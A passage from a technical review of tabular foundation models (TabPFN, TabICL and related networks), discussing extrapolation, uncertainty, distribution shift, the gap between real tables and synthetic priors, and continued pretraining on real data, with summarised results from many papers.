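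TabPFN v2 is overconfident about quadratics and underconfident about steps, and no single interval width would have suited both. A few points between −1 and 1 barely constrain the label at 4. The right width depends on how often functions that look alike inside the range diverge outside it, and that frequency has to come from a prior. Exact inference would reach 95% coverage on average over tasks drawn from its own prior, but its coverage on any particular function could be far higher or lower. Coverage outside the range therefore measures how well the prior agrees with the functions the researchers chose.

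That reasoning also assumes that the network still approximates exact inference so far outside the range. According to *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), this assumption fails for inputs that never occurred in training. The table is at least reassuring in that TabPFN's intervals outside the range became wider with more context rows for all four functions, so extra data from inside the range didn't make the network more confident outside it.

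The Gaussian process did worse in almost every case. Its predictions quickly returned to zero outside the range, often with narrow intervals, and on the quadratic function its intervals missed more than 90% of the labels. Its settings came from the context alone, which has no points further out to test them against.

Forecasting offers a more practical test, since every forecast extrapolates in time. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) compares ApolloPFN, a PFN designed for time series, with TabPFN-TS, which adapts TabPFN to forecasting. On electricity prices, solar energy and air quality, TabPFN-TS's intervals covered too few outcomes more often than ApolloPFN's did, especially at the lower and middle confidence levels. ApolloPFN is the paper's own model, so the comparison isn't neutral, but it suggests that including realistic time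 series in the prior improves the intervals.

Sparse data alone need not make the predictions overconfident. In *Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026), the network filled in 4,000 artificial cross-sections of soil layers from a few vertical soundings. Its 90% intervals covered 89.2% of the missing values and were about 38% narrower than those of kriging, the form of Gaussian process that geologists use. But filling gaps between soundings is much safer than predicting far beyond the last one.

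Conventional methods also extrapolate poorly. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 of them on seven engineering datasets. Most of the tests required predictions beyond the training range, such as the strength of concrete older than any specimen in the training data. The others involved a new type of engine fault and a change of season. For the 11 methods that always gave an interval, the average coverage of 95% intervals fell to between 40% and 75%. TabPFN v2's coverage of 43% and 68% on the quadratic function is within that range, though a toy function is only loosely comparable to engineering data.

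The remaining method could decline to answer, and on average it declined 85% of these queries. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the range of the labels. Lawal and colleagues point out that no method that learns only from the original data can guarantee coverage in such conditions.

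## What happens when the rows to predict differ from the labelled rows?

A standard generator draws the context and the queries from the same task, so during training the network never has to predict for a hospital, year or type of customer that is missing from the context. In practice it often has to, as when a bank has labels only for old loans but wants predictions for new applicants.

Whether a table involves a shift can depend on what the predictions are for. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two analysts with the same table of transactions. One is looking for fraud among past transactions, so a random sample of rows is a fair test. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, so the test rows have to come after the training rows. A random split would make the second analyst's predictions look better than they are.

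### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of features and labels can be factored in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a bank that used to lend mostly to homeowners starts lending to students, and students default exactly as often as homeowners with the same income and debts did. Exact inference under a separable prior needs no correction for this shift, because the same labelling rule applies to the new rows. Its predictions only become less certain where the context has few rows.

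SCM priors aren't separable, however, so the network also treats the query's own features as evidence about the labelling rule. Kobialka and colleagues show that this changes the predicted probability of a label by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(p_t(y\mid x),\; p_t(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_t(x)\big]},$$

where the covariance and the mean run over tasks $t$, weighted by their probability given the context. In one of their examples, each of two classes clusters around an unknown centre, and the context has many rows from class 0 but few from class 1. A query far from both clusters then becomes more likely to belong to class 1, because the centre of class 1 is less certain and could be nearby. This is good reasoning if the query comes from the same task. If it is far away only because another laboratory calibrates its instruments differently, its position is no evidence about the centres and the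 adjustment is a mistake. A larger context doesn't necessarily help, because the proof that the query's influence fades covers only queries typical of the task on which the posterior settles.

Label shift is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients had flu in the summer and 50% have it in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms all year. The correct adjustment multiplies the odds of flu by nine, so a patient with a predicted risk of 30% based on the summer records has a winter risk of 79%. The network can't make this adjustment itself, because in the original design each query draws only on the context, and so the network couldn't estimate the new proportion even from a thousand unlabelled winter patients. But a user who knows the proportion can easily adjust the output.

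Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$ itself. For example, a recession can make people default more often than people with the same income and debts did before. A rule learned from the old labels then no longer holds, and unlabelled new rows may not show that it has changed. Every predictor has this problem. A PFN could do better only if its prior contained useful information about how such rules change.

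### New groups and later dates

Shifts hurt all methods, so a drop in a PFN's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the drop in other methods. *Beyond IID* makes this comparison on 142 datasets. In tasks with a time order, the test rows come after all the training rows, and in grouped tasks they come from groups, such as hospitals or countries, that don't appear in training. The paper compares three untuned pretrained models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with tuned ensembles of boosted trees and of neural networks.

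The pretrained models did best on small tables and random splits, and fell behind on both temporal and grouped tasks. But 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest, so the researchers fitted a model that predicted the rank of the best pretrained model from several properties of each dataset. Only having more than 100,000 rows and having a grouped split had significant effects. This suggests that pretrained models lose about as much as conventional ones when the test rows are only later in time, but lose more when the test rows come from unseen groups.

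Some of that weakness may come from the benchmark's preprocessing. *Beyond IID* either removes the column that identifies the group or replaces it with a summary of the group, and TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better without this step.

The gap has since narrowed. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on both grouped and temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows. On the full benchmark, tuned neural networks are still ahead in both categories. The comparison differs slightly from the official one because the TabPFN models had access to the group identifier on some grouped datasets.

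### Three datasets from TableShift

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models on three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of real distribution shifts in tabular data.

| Dataset | Label | What differs in the shifted rows | Context rows | Shifted test rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
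| HELOC | repayment of a home-equity credit line | proportions of the outcomes | 2,220 | 6,914 |
| Childhood Lead | high lead level in a child's blood | household poverty level | 11,807 | 11,466 |
| Voting | voter turnout | Southern US states instead of other regions | 37,548 | 23,103 |

The area under the ROC curve was between 0.003 and 0.060 lower on the shifted rows than on ordinary test rows. Childhood Lead had the largest drops and Voting the smallest. Models that did better on ordinary rows generally did better on shifted rows too.

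Loza and colleagues didn't test any tree ensembles, so the drops can't be attributed to anything specific to PFNs. They note that an earlier TableShift study found the same relationship between ordinary and shifted performance in conventional models, which makes it more likely that any good predictor would show these losses.

The HELOC result is puzzling because label shift alone shouldn't change the area under the ROC curve. That area is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on how many cases of each kind there are. If it dropped on HELOC, the distribution of features within each class probably changed as well.

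The paper also compares models by their training data, but this comparison is unsound. It groups TabPFN v2, 2.5, 2.6 and 3 with Google's TabFM as models trained on real data. However, v2 and TabPFN-3 were trained on synthetic tables, and TabPFN-2.5 used real data only in fine-tuning. The paper's description of TabFM also mentions hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets.

The average drop was about 0.019 in the supposed real-data group and 0.012 in the synthetic group, which consists of TabICL, TabICLv2 and LimiX. The comparison is mostly between the TabPFN family and other models trained on synthetic data, so it can't show whether real training data makes predictions more robust. The averages also cover different datasets, since Loza and colleagues left out Voting results for TabFM and LimiX, which needed too much compute.

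### Covariate shift

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) considered TabPFN v2 a practical choice for small datasets and under covariate shift, though it found tree-based models better for tabular tasks in general. It listed other distribution shifts, and features that go missing, among v2's weaknesses. Its successor, *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2.5 in Open Environments* (2026), also judged TabPFN suitable for covariate shift, and for tasks with unequal class sizes.

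This fits the theory, since covariate shift doesn't change the labelling rule. It is also consistent with the poor extrapolation results in the previous section, because a shift can change how common certain rows are without moving any outside the range of the context.

Users can also reduce the problem by choosing context rows that resemble the queries. *CRUMB* (2026) clusters the queries and matches the context to them. It tests three PFNs on three real datasets, filtered to create shifts of increasing strength. CRUMB's lead over a method that clusters the training rows grew steadily with the strength of the shift. This shows that when only part of the table fits in the context, some of the loss under covariate shift comes from which rows are chosen. The results don't show how trees would have done under the same shifts.

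### Changed class proportions

*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) studied label shift on 11 two-class datasets. TabPFN-2.5 was given contexts of 100 to 1,000 labelled rows, of which 5% to 30% belonged to the rare class, and was tested on equal numbers of rows from each class. Its probabilities were biased towards the common class. They were well calibrated when the context was also balanced.

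This pattern, which McDowell and colleagues call a bias, would also appear on a balanced test set if the probabilities were accurate for the context's population. If they are, the best remedy is to predict the rare class whenever its probability exceeds its share of the context, rather than when it exceeds 50%. McDowell and colleagues found that this threshold gave roughly the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). The next table shows the averages over all datasets and settings.

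| Method | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Lower threshold | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Fewer rows from the common class | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Repeated rows from the rare class | 62.1% | 25.9% |

Repeating rare rows did more harm than good. McDowell and colleagues suggest that the network fits the repeated rows too closely.

The lower threshold is right if the new classes are equally common. Lee, in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, proposes a correction called DistPFN for when the new proportions are unknown. An unofficial summary on the website Papernotes gives the formula. If $\hat p(y)$ is the network's prediction and $p_{\text{context}}(y)$ is the class's share of the context, the corrected probability is

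$$\tilde p(y) \;\propto\; \hat p(y)\cdot\frac{\hat p(y)}{p_{\text{context}}(y)} .$$

An exact correction would have the new class proportion in the numerator of the fraction, but DistPFN uses the prediction itself. If one of two classes makes up 10% of the context, DistPFN chooses that class when its predicted probability is above 25%. The threshold would be 50% without a correction and 10% with the exact correction for equally common new classes. On the log-odds scale, 25% is halfway between 10% and 50%, so DistPFN applies half of the correction for balanced classes. A variant, DistPFN-T, also adjusts the strength of the correction according to how far the prediction is from the context's class proportions.

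Lee tested both on 253 datasets by oversampling rare classes in the context and leaving the test rows unchanged. The table shows accuracies from the Papernotes summary. CatBoost is a boosted-tree method, and RealMLP is a neural network trained separately on each dataset.

| Method | No shift | Weakest shift | Strongest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 80.3% | 77.4% | 66.5% |
| RealMLP | 79.4% | 76.0% | 67.7% |
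| TabICL | 80.6% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| TabICL with DistPFN-T | 80.6% | 78.6% | 77.1% |
| TabPFN v2 | 81.8% | 79.7% | 75.9% |
| TabPFN v2 with DistPFN | 81.8% | 79.9% | 78.3% |
| TabPFN v2 with DistPFN-T | 81.8% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| TabPFN v2 with the true proportions | 81.8% | 80.3% | 79.2% |

These figures need some caution because the summary's introduction and table disagree. According to the introduction, DistPFN raised TabPFN v2's accuracy from 72.7% to 76.9% at the strongest shift, which doesn't match the table.

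If the table is roughly right, label shift isn't a special weakness of PFNs. Under the strongest shift, CatBoost lost 13.8 percentage points and TabPFN v2 lost 5.9. Lee argues that PFNs favour the common class because they attend directly to the training rows. That may well be true, but the conventional methods in this test lost more. The corrected PFNs also have an unfair advantage in the table, because the same formula would work on CatBoost's probabilities, but the summary gives no results for a corrected CatBoost.

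DistPFN doesn't reduce accuracy when there is no shift, which is a little surprising. If the context's class proportions are correct, moving the threshold away from 50% should lower accuracy whenever a prediction falls between the old and new thresholds. Presumably few predictions fell in that range.

### Rare groups and strategic applicants

Kim and colleagues' simulation of changed group proportions also shows why TabPFN-3 did so badly on the worst group. For queries from the two common groups, a median of 97% of the network's weighted vote came from rows in the query's own group. For queries from the two rare groups, the median was only 23%, so rows from other groups largely decided the prediction.

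Kim and colleagues then retrained the part of the network that sets these weights, using an objective that emphasises the worst group. This changed only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the network. The median share rose to 56% for rare groups and fell to 64% for common ones, and accuracy on the worst group improved.

Any method that minimises average error can neglect rare groups, so the low accuracy doesn't show that PFNs are worse than trees. Better inference from the same features can't always solve the problem either, because groups with different labelling rules may overlap in their features. A change in the groups' proportions then changes $p(y\mid x)$ for the whole population, which is a concept shift.

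People can also cause a shift by reacting to the predictions. If a bank rewards applicants for having few credit cards, some will close cards before applying, without becoming any less likely to default. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* proves that such changes bias PFNs' predictions because the altered data don't match the training prior. A tree model trained on earlier applicants should have a similar problem, since the number of cards no longer has the same relationship to default.

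The paper's correction, SPN, adds context rows that imitate how people will change their features. It improved on both uncorrected pretrained models and classical methods. Changing the context requires no retraining, which is convenient here, but the correction presumably depends on a good guess about how applicants will react.

### Training on shifted tables

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), an early attempt to build shifts into the prior, deals with changes over time. Its generator uses one SCM to produce the rows and a second to change the first one's parameters as time passes. Each row has a time index, so the network can learn from the context how the labelling rule has been changing and extrapolate the trend to later queries, which may help it handle some concept shifts. On 18 datasets, it reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the strongest competing method.

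A later test was less encouraging. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how shifts affect PFNs on 14 datasets in *When to Trust a PFN*, which is mainly about a detector for harmful shifts. Changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a loss of 83.5. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points on seven datasets, which the researchers count as harmful. On the same datasets, Drift-Resilient TabPFN lowered accuracy on the shifted rows by 1.4 points on average, and by 2.2 points on the seven harmful shifts, all of which remained harmful.

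This is good evidence that training on one kind of shift doesn't protect against shifts in general, but it isn't a fair test of the 2024 network's original purpose. Half of the 14 datasets contain images or texts that another network had converted into numbers. The three datasets on which results became measurably worse are all image datasets, with shifts such as a change from photographs to drawings. A prior about gradual change over time is of little use for such shifts. The 2024 network is also older than the TabPFN-2.5 that Nguyen and colleagues used in their main experiments, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the prior.

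In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) train on a wider range of shifts. Half of their training tasks combine rows from up to four related environments. Some environments differ in how often certain features or labels occur, and others in the mechanisms that produce the features. The model's input doesn't include which environment each row comes from. On ordinary classification benchmarks, this training improved the model's average rank against four other models from 2.40 to 2.17. Combining environments within a task worked better than spreading the same environments across separate tasks.

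Even so, TAFFY's training draws the context and the queries from the same mix of environments. The network learns to handle a mixed population, which may help with rare groups, but it isn't trained to predict for an environment missing from the context. Li and colleagues report better results on standard benchmarks, but these don't show that TAFFY does better under shift.

TabPFN-3.5 was trained to do this, on the grouped tables in its prior. It did better than TabPFN-3 on BeyondArena's grouped datasets, which is the most relevant evidence so far that such training helps. But it also did better in every other category, and Prior Labs had doubled the width of the network's main transformer and changed how it encodes each cell. Measuring the effect of the grouped tables would require training the same network with and without them.

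## How far are real tables from the synthetic priors, and does it matter?

Developers keep making their generators more realistic because they assume that a network predicts better on tables that resemble its training data. The evidence looks contradictory. Measurements of the distance between real tables and a prior suggest that distance hardly matters, but experiments that train the same network on different priors suggest that the prior matters a lot.

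### Telling real tables from synthetic ones

*Mind the Gap?* (Davies, de Menezes e Silva Filho and Ajmeri, 2026) compares three sources of training tables: T4, a large collection scraped from the web; 384 curated datasets from the competition site Kaggle; and the original TabICL prior, chosen because its code and default settings are public.

Tables of different shapes can't be compared cell by cell, so the researchers summarised each table in 70 numbers. Sixty describe the average histogram of a column's values and how much the histograms vary between columns. The other ten include the number of columns, the share of categorical columns, the average skewness and the strength of the correlations between numerical columns.

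They then trained a boosted-tree classifier on these numbers to tell real tables from synthetic ones. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.9997 for web tables and 0.997 for Kaggle tables. When both groups of tables came from the same source, the AUC was about 0.5, as expected.

Near-perfect separation does not necessarily mean that the tables differ greatly, because a classifier can tell them apart by one consistent difference. The same method separated web tables from Kaggle tables with an AUC of 0.91, although both sets are real.

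Davies and colleagues also measured coverage, which here means the share of one group of tables that lies close to another group. For each synthetic table, they calculated the average distance to its five nearest synthetic neighbours, then set a limit at the 95th percentile of these averages. A real table counts as covered if its average distance to the five nearest synthetic tables is within that limit.

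| Tables | Covered by | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Web | TabICL prior | 9% |
| Kaggle | TabICL prior | 16% |
| TabICL prior | Web | 99% |
| TabICL prior | Kaggle | 98% |
| Kaggle | Web | 97% |
| Web | Kaggle | 83% |

The synthetic tables cover a small part of the region that real tables occupy. The exact percentages are less informative because they depend on the features used to compare them. With column histograms alone, for example, the prior covers 25% of web tables and 42% of Kaggle tables.

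### Can better settings close the gap?

TabICL's generator has settings such as the maximum number of classes, the probability of a categorical column, and whether neural networks or trees link the variables. Davies and colleagues tried more than 86,000 combinations. For each one, they trained a classifier to separate 200 of its tables from 200 real ones, and the lowest AUC was still above 0.95. When they drew 1,000 tables from the best combinations, the AUC went back up to about 0.999, and coverage of web tables was only 6% to 13%. A separate search that also rewarded coverage reached 22% coverage of web tables and 19% of Kaggle tables.

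They conclude that the mismatch is a structural limitation of this prior, and suspect that similar priors share it. The first claim seems right, but none of the settings they varied directly controls the shape of the numerical columns, and the classifier relied mostly on column shapes.

A redesigned generator can do much better. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (Zhao, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares four priors with the datasets in the TabArena and TALENT benchmarks. It describes each table by 21 numbers, three of which concern the relationship between features and label. A real dataset counts as covered if it is closer to some synthetic table than that table's fifth-nearest synthetic neighbour is. The generators for Mitra and TabSwift are reconstructions from the published descriptions.

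| Prior | TabArena classification | TabArena regression | TALENT classification | TALENT regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 7.9% | – | 11.0% | – |
| TabSwift | 0.0% | 15.4% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Mitra | 13.2% | 23.1% | 26.5% | 24.0% |
| TabICLv2 | 57.9% | 69.2% | 68.5% | 59.0% |

These percentages also depend on how coverage is defined. For TabICLv2 on TabArena classification, coverage ranges from 37% to 84% as the number of neighbours used to set the limit goes from 1 to 20. But TabICLv2 came first and Mitra second at every setting, so the large improvement from TabICL to TabICLv2 is probably real. Column shapes usually account for the largest share of the remaining distance, about a third for TabICL and half for TabSwift. None of the four generators produces missing values, which are common in real tables.

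### Does distance predict performance?

If distance from the prior hurts performance, TabICL should rank lower against other methods on tables farther from it. Davies and colleagues tested this on TALENT's 200 or so classification datasets. They ranked TabICL against eight other methods, including boosted trees, logistic regression and AutoGluon, and correlated its rank on each dataset with that dataset's distance from the five nearest synthetic tables. They repeated this for six ways of representing a table, three of which use TabICL's internal representation.

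| Representation | Share covered | Correlation of distance with rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 features | 17% | 0.084 | 0.28 |
| Column histograms | 24% | 0.103 | 0.19 |
| Correlation histograms | 31% | 0.145 | 0.17 |
| TabICL's columns | 23% | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| TabICL's rows | 66% | 0.138 | 0.08 |
| TabICL's rows and columns | 60% | 0.138 | 0.08 |

A positive correlation means that TabICL ranked worse on distant datasets. None of the correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level. When the researchers replaced the rank with TabICL's AUC relative to the average or the best method, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.05. These results are surprising if one thinks of a PFN as working only near its training data.

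But the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Davies and colleagues calculate that 200 datasets would usually reveal a correlation above 0.2. Judging by their p-values, most of the comparisons used only about 164 datasets, and the one with correlation histograms used about 90. For TabICL's row representation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is then roughly −0.02 to 0.29. All six correlations with rank are in the expected direction, but that is weak evidence because they use much the same datasets.

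Two further checks by Davies and colleagues are less informative than they seem. Adjusting for table size and class balance changed little. Also adjusting for skewness, kurtosis and the share of categorical columns reduced the correlation for TabICL's rows to 0.025. But these properties are part of what makes a table distant from the prior, so this adjustment could remove a real effect. The null result also appeared on TabArena. But according to Qu and colleagues, TabArena's results for TabICL come from version 1.1, which had extra training on an early version of the TabICLv2 prior. Davies and colleagues measured distances to the older prior.

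### What the distances leave out

A bigger problem is that the 70 features describe the columns but not how the label depends on them. Suppose two tables have the same ten columns of random zeros and ones. In the first, the label equals one of the columns. In the second, the label is the row's parity (whether it has an odd or even number of ones), which is the hard rule from McCarter's tests. The tables would have nearly identical values on all 70 features, but only the first rule is easy to learn. By contrast, the coverage error defined by Hülskamp and colleagues depends only on the labelling rule.

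Davies and colleagues consider TabICL's internal representation the strongest test, because the network bases its predictions on it. But as Qu and colleagues point out, the original TabICL condenses each row before it processes the labels. Its column and row representations therefore seem to contain no information about the labelling rule either. A network might also represent an unfamiliar table much like a familiar one because it does not detect what is unusual about it. Distance in the network's representation would then be small for the very tables it predicts badly.

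Relative performance also hides some effects. If TabICL and boosted trees both did worse on distant tables, TabICL's rank would stay the same. That matters to an analyst who wants to know how accurate the predictions will be, though not to one choosing between methods. TALENT may also leave out the tables on which PFNs fail most clearly, such as the exact formulas in TabularMath.

Zhao and colleagues did include some information about labels and still found little sign that distance matters for individual datasets. Models with closer priors had lower errors on 72% to 86% of datasets, but mainly because TabICLv2 had both the broadest prior and the best results. Once they subtracted each model's average closeness, the relationship mostly disappeared. In comparisons among the other three models, the one with the closer prior usually did worse.

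This second null result makes it less likely that Davies and colleagues just had bad luck. It doesn't settle the matter, because the descriptors measure at most two features at a time. They would distinguish a copied column from parity, but not parity from random labels.

### One network, different priors

Finished models differ in architecture and training as well as in their priors. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, removed these differences by training one small network, nanoTabPFN, on 40,000 tables from each of twelve priors. Three of the priors came from earlier models. The other nine were variants of their own prior, O'PRIOR, which combines up to four ingredients:

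- plain mechanisms, where one family of random functions, such as neural networks, trees or Gaussian processes, generates the whole table;
- hybrid mechanisms, where several families generate different variables of the same table;
- realism, which adds heavy-tailed columns, missing values, redundant features, noisy labels and similar irregularities to the finished table;
- shift, which makes the query rows differ from the context rows, for example by including a feature that predicts the label only in the context.

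The table shows the average AUC on 21 TabArena datasets and 31 datasets from OpenML-CC18, another benchmark.

| Prior | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Plain | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Plain + moderate realism | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| Plain + strong realism | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Plain + shift | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Hybrid | 0.834 | 0.823 |
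| Plain + hybrid | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Plain + hybrid + strong realism | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| Plain + hybrid + shift | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| All four, with gradually increasing difficulty | 0.819 | 0.825 |

Strong realism clearly helped when the mechanisms were plain, but hybrid mechanisms without added realism helped slightly more. Adding realism to hybrid mechanisms brought no further gain on TabArena and reduced the AUC on OpenML-CC18 by 0.03. Bouadi and colleagues think that 40,000 tables were too few for the network to handle so much variation, and they expect the combination to perform best with longer training, but they didn't test this. They report no repeated training runs, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

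The short training also exaggerates the gap between O'PRIOR and the older priors. The TabPFN v1 prior's AUC of 0.576 is barely better than guessing. But in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained nanoTabPFN on 250,000 tables and got AUCs of 0.84 to 0.87 from the TabPFN v1 and TabICL priors, though on a slightly different set of TabArena datasets.

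A test of the networks' internal representations gives the same impression. Bouadi and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on each network's last layer to recognise types of vehicle. The classifier was 67% accurate with the full O'PRIOR network and 40% with the network trained on TabICLv2's prior, about the same as with an untrained network (39%). So by the time training stopped, the network had learned very little from the TabICLv2 prior that was useful for this dataset. The experiment partly measures how quickly a network learns from each prior, which isn't the same as how good the network eventually becomes.

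The prior also matters in longer training runs. Qu and colleagues changed one component of TabICLv2 at a time, training each version for 280,000 steps, and the prior had the largest effect. With the old TabICL prior, the new architecture did worse than the original TabICL. But the old architecture did no better with the new prior than with its own, so a better prior helps only if the network can use it. *SOMTab* (2026) also found that accuracy differed between three priors on one architecture, although only on 15 datasets where its model had done relatively badly.

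### Varied rules or realistic columns?

These results are compatible with those of Davies and colleagues. Bouadi and colleagues changed the prior and measured average performance, while Davies and colleagues kept the prior fixed and asked which tables had worse results. A poor prior could worsen predictions both on tables close to it and on tables far from it.

Variety in the labelling rules would explain this pattern. In the linear-regression experiments described earlier, networks trained on enough different tasks learned a general method that also worked on new ones. If something similar happens in tabular PFNs, more varied rules should improve predictions even for tables whose columns look nothing like the training data. The similarity between a table's columns and the prior would then be a poor predictor of the error.

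Tree-based priors offer a fairly direct test of whether realistic columns matter, because they combine complicated rules with very simple columns. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Mitra, drew features from simple distributions such as the normal and used random trees to produce the labels. Networks trained on a single tree-based prior averaged an AUC of 0.831 to 0.849 on real datasets, compared with 0.857 for an SCM prior. Since these networks did almost as well without realistic columns, such columns can't be very important.

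Combining priors worked better still. The SCM-trained network had an AUC of only 0.751 on tables from extra trees, a tree-based generator, while a network trained on those tables reached 0.871. Adding extra trees to the SCM prior raised the AUC on real data from 0.857 to 0.866, and adding gradient-boosted trees as well raised it to 0.870. Another generator was the best tree-based prior when used alone, but the SCM-trained network already had an AUC of 0.960 on its tables, and adding it to the SCM prior raised the AUC on real data only to 0.862.

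Adding new rules to the prior doesn't always help, however. The SCM-trained network had even more trouble with random-forest tables (AUC 0.708), but including them in the prior raised the AUC on real data by only 0.001. In *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers*, den Breejen, Bae and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on uncorrelated columns with extremely irregular tree rules. Without fine-tuning, it was clearly less accurate than one trained on the TabPFN v1 prior, though mixing the two priors did no harm. A prior therefore seems to need many rules of the kinds that occur in real data, not just variety.

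The gains from O'PRIOR's realism are consistent with this explanation, because the realism step changes the labelling rules as well as the columns. For example, if the label is twice a feature and the generator replaces that feature with its exponential, the label becomes twice the logarithm of the new feature. The step also adds label noise and effects that differ between groups of rows. By Bouadi and colleagues' own measure, the full O'PRIOR matched the column distributions of four real datasets slightly less well than TabICLv2's prior, but their correlations better.

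Nobody has varied the column distributions and the links between variables separately in a full-sized model. Davies and colleagues suggest training two new versions of TabICL. One would keep the causal graphs but use column distributions from real tables, and the other would have realistic columns but scrambled links between variables. Comparing their accuracy with the original's would show fairly directly how much realistic columns contribute, but each version needs a full pretraining run, and the researchers didn't have the resources for that.

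## Does pretraining on real data help?

Further training on real tables improves networks pretrained on synthetic ones. But the tables that helped most were also unusually large, and in the one comparison that matched table sizes, priors built from real datasets did worse than most synthetic priors.

### What happens to the Bayesian reading

Developers can train on real tables from the start, as Ma, Thomas and colleagues (2024) did in *TabDPT*. A network's loss is still lowest at the PPD, because this holds for any distribution of training tasks, including a finite list of tables. But the PPD for such a list isn't what a user wants, because a few context rows would usually identify the table they came from, and exact inference could then look up the query in it. Any new table a user brings, such as a bank's, is not on the list, so strictly speaking it is off-support. TabDPT can be useful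 only if the network learns a general method instead of memorising the list. Transformers learned such a method in the linear-regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues when there were enough training tasks.

*Real-TabPFN* (Garg, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses continued pretraining, which takes a network already trained on synthetic data and trains it further on many real tables. The network starts near the PPD of the synthetic prior and moves some way towards that of the real tables. How far it moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so its output isn't the PPD of any prior we could name. Mixing the two sources gives a clearer target. *FTFM* (2026) draws half of its later training tasks from real tables and half from an SCM prior, so its target is the PPD under an equal mixture of the two.

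Fine-tuning, in the narrow sense, adjusts the weights on the user's own table, by repeatedly splitting its labelled rows into context and queries. Those rows then count twice, once in changing the weights and again as context for the final prediction. Bayesian inference uses each row once, under a prior fixed beforehand, so the result is no longer a PPD and may be overconfident. It may still be more accurate, which the user can check on rows kept out of the fine-tuning. (Prior Labs also calls its real-data version of TabPFN-2.5 "fine-tuned", but that was continued pretraining, which happens before any user's table is involved.)

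Real training data doesn't make the predictions coherent either. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting a wine's quality without knowing its colour. One leaves out the colour column, and the other predicts the colour first, then averages the quality predictions for red and white, weighted by the predicted probability of each colour. The two results would agree if they came from a single joint distribution, but all six models in the study, including TabDPT 1.2, failed this test on every dataset.

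TabDPT came closest to passing on six of the seven regression datasets. Surprisingly, given that its training constantly swaps the roles of features and labels, it was among the less consistent models in a stricter test, which compares the joint distributions obtained by predicting two columns in either order. These failures show that the models differ from the true distribution, but not that they are far from the posterior predictive distribution. Leaving out a column removes evidence about the task, so even exact inference can fail with a finite context.

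### Real-TabPFN

Garg and colleagues started from TabPFN v2 and trained it for 20,000 more steps on 71 hand-picked tables from OpenML and Kaggle. Each step used a single table, with 60% of its rows as context and 40% as queries. On average, the network saw each table about 280 times, so it could easily have overfitted or forgotten what it had learned from synthetic data. To prevent this, the researchers used a very low learning rate and added a penalty to the usual loss:

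$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \frac{0.003}{2}\,\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2 .$$

Here $w$ stands for the current weights and $w_0$ for TabPFN v2's original weights, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance between them. The whole run used one RTX 2080 Ti, an ordinary gaming graphics card.

On 29 classification datasets, the mean normalised AUC rose from 0.954 to 0.976. The worst method on each dataset scores 0 and the best scores 1, so the average gap to the best method roughly halved. The absolute gain is small. If the methods' AUCs on a dataset ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, an increase of 0.022 in the normalised score would be an increase of 0.0022 in AUC.

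The choice of tables made a big difference:

| Real tables used | Number of tables | Typical size | Change in normalised AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML and Kaggle | 71 | 10,000–100,000 rows, tens of features | +0.022 |
| OpenML only | part of the 71 | as above | +0.019 |
| Kaggle only | part of the 71 | as above | +0.015 |
| GitTables (files from GitHub) | 658 | 1,000 rows, 9 features | smaller gain |
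| CommonCrawl (web pages) | about 97,000 | 100 rows, 7 features | loss |

The web tables made the network worse, although they outnumbered the curated ones by more than a thousand to one. Garg and colleagues had already used logistic regression and random forests to filter out noisy web tables, and they mainly blame the small size of those that remained.

### Better tables or just larger ones?

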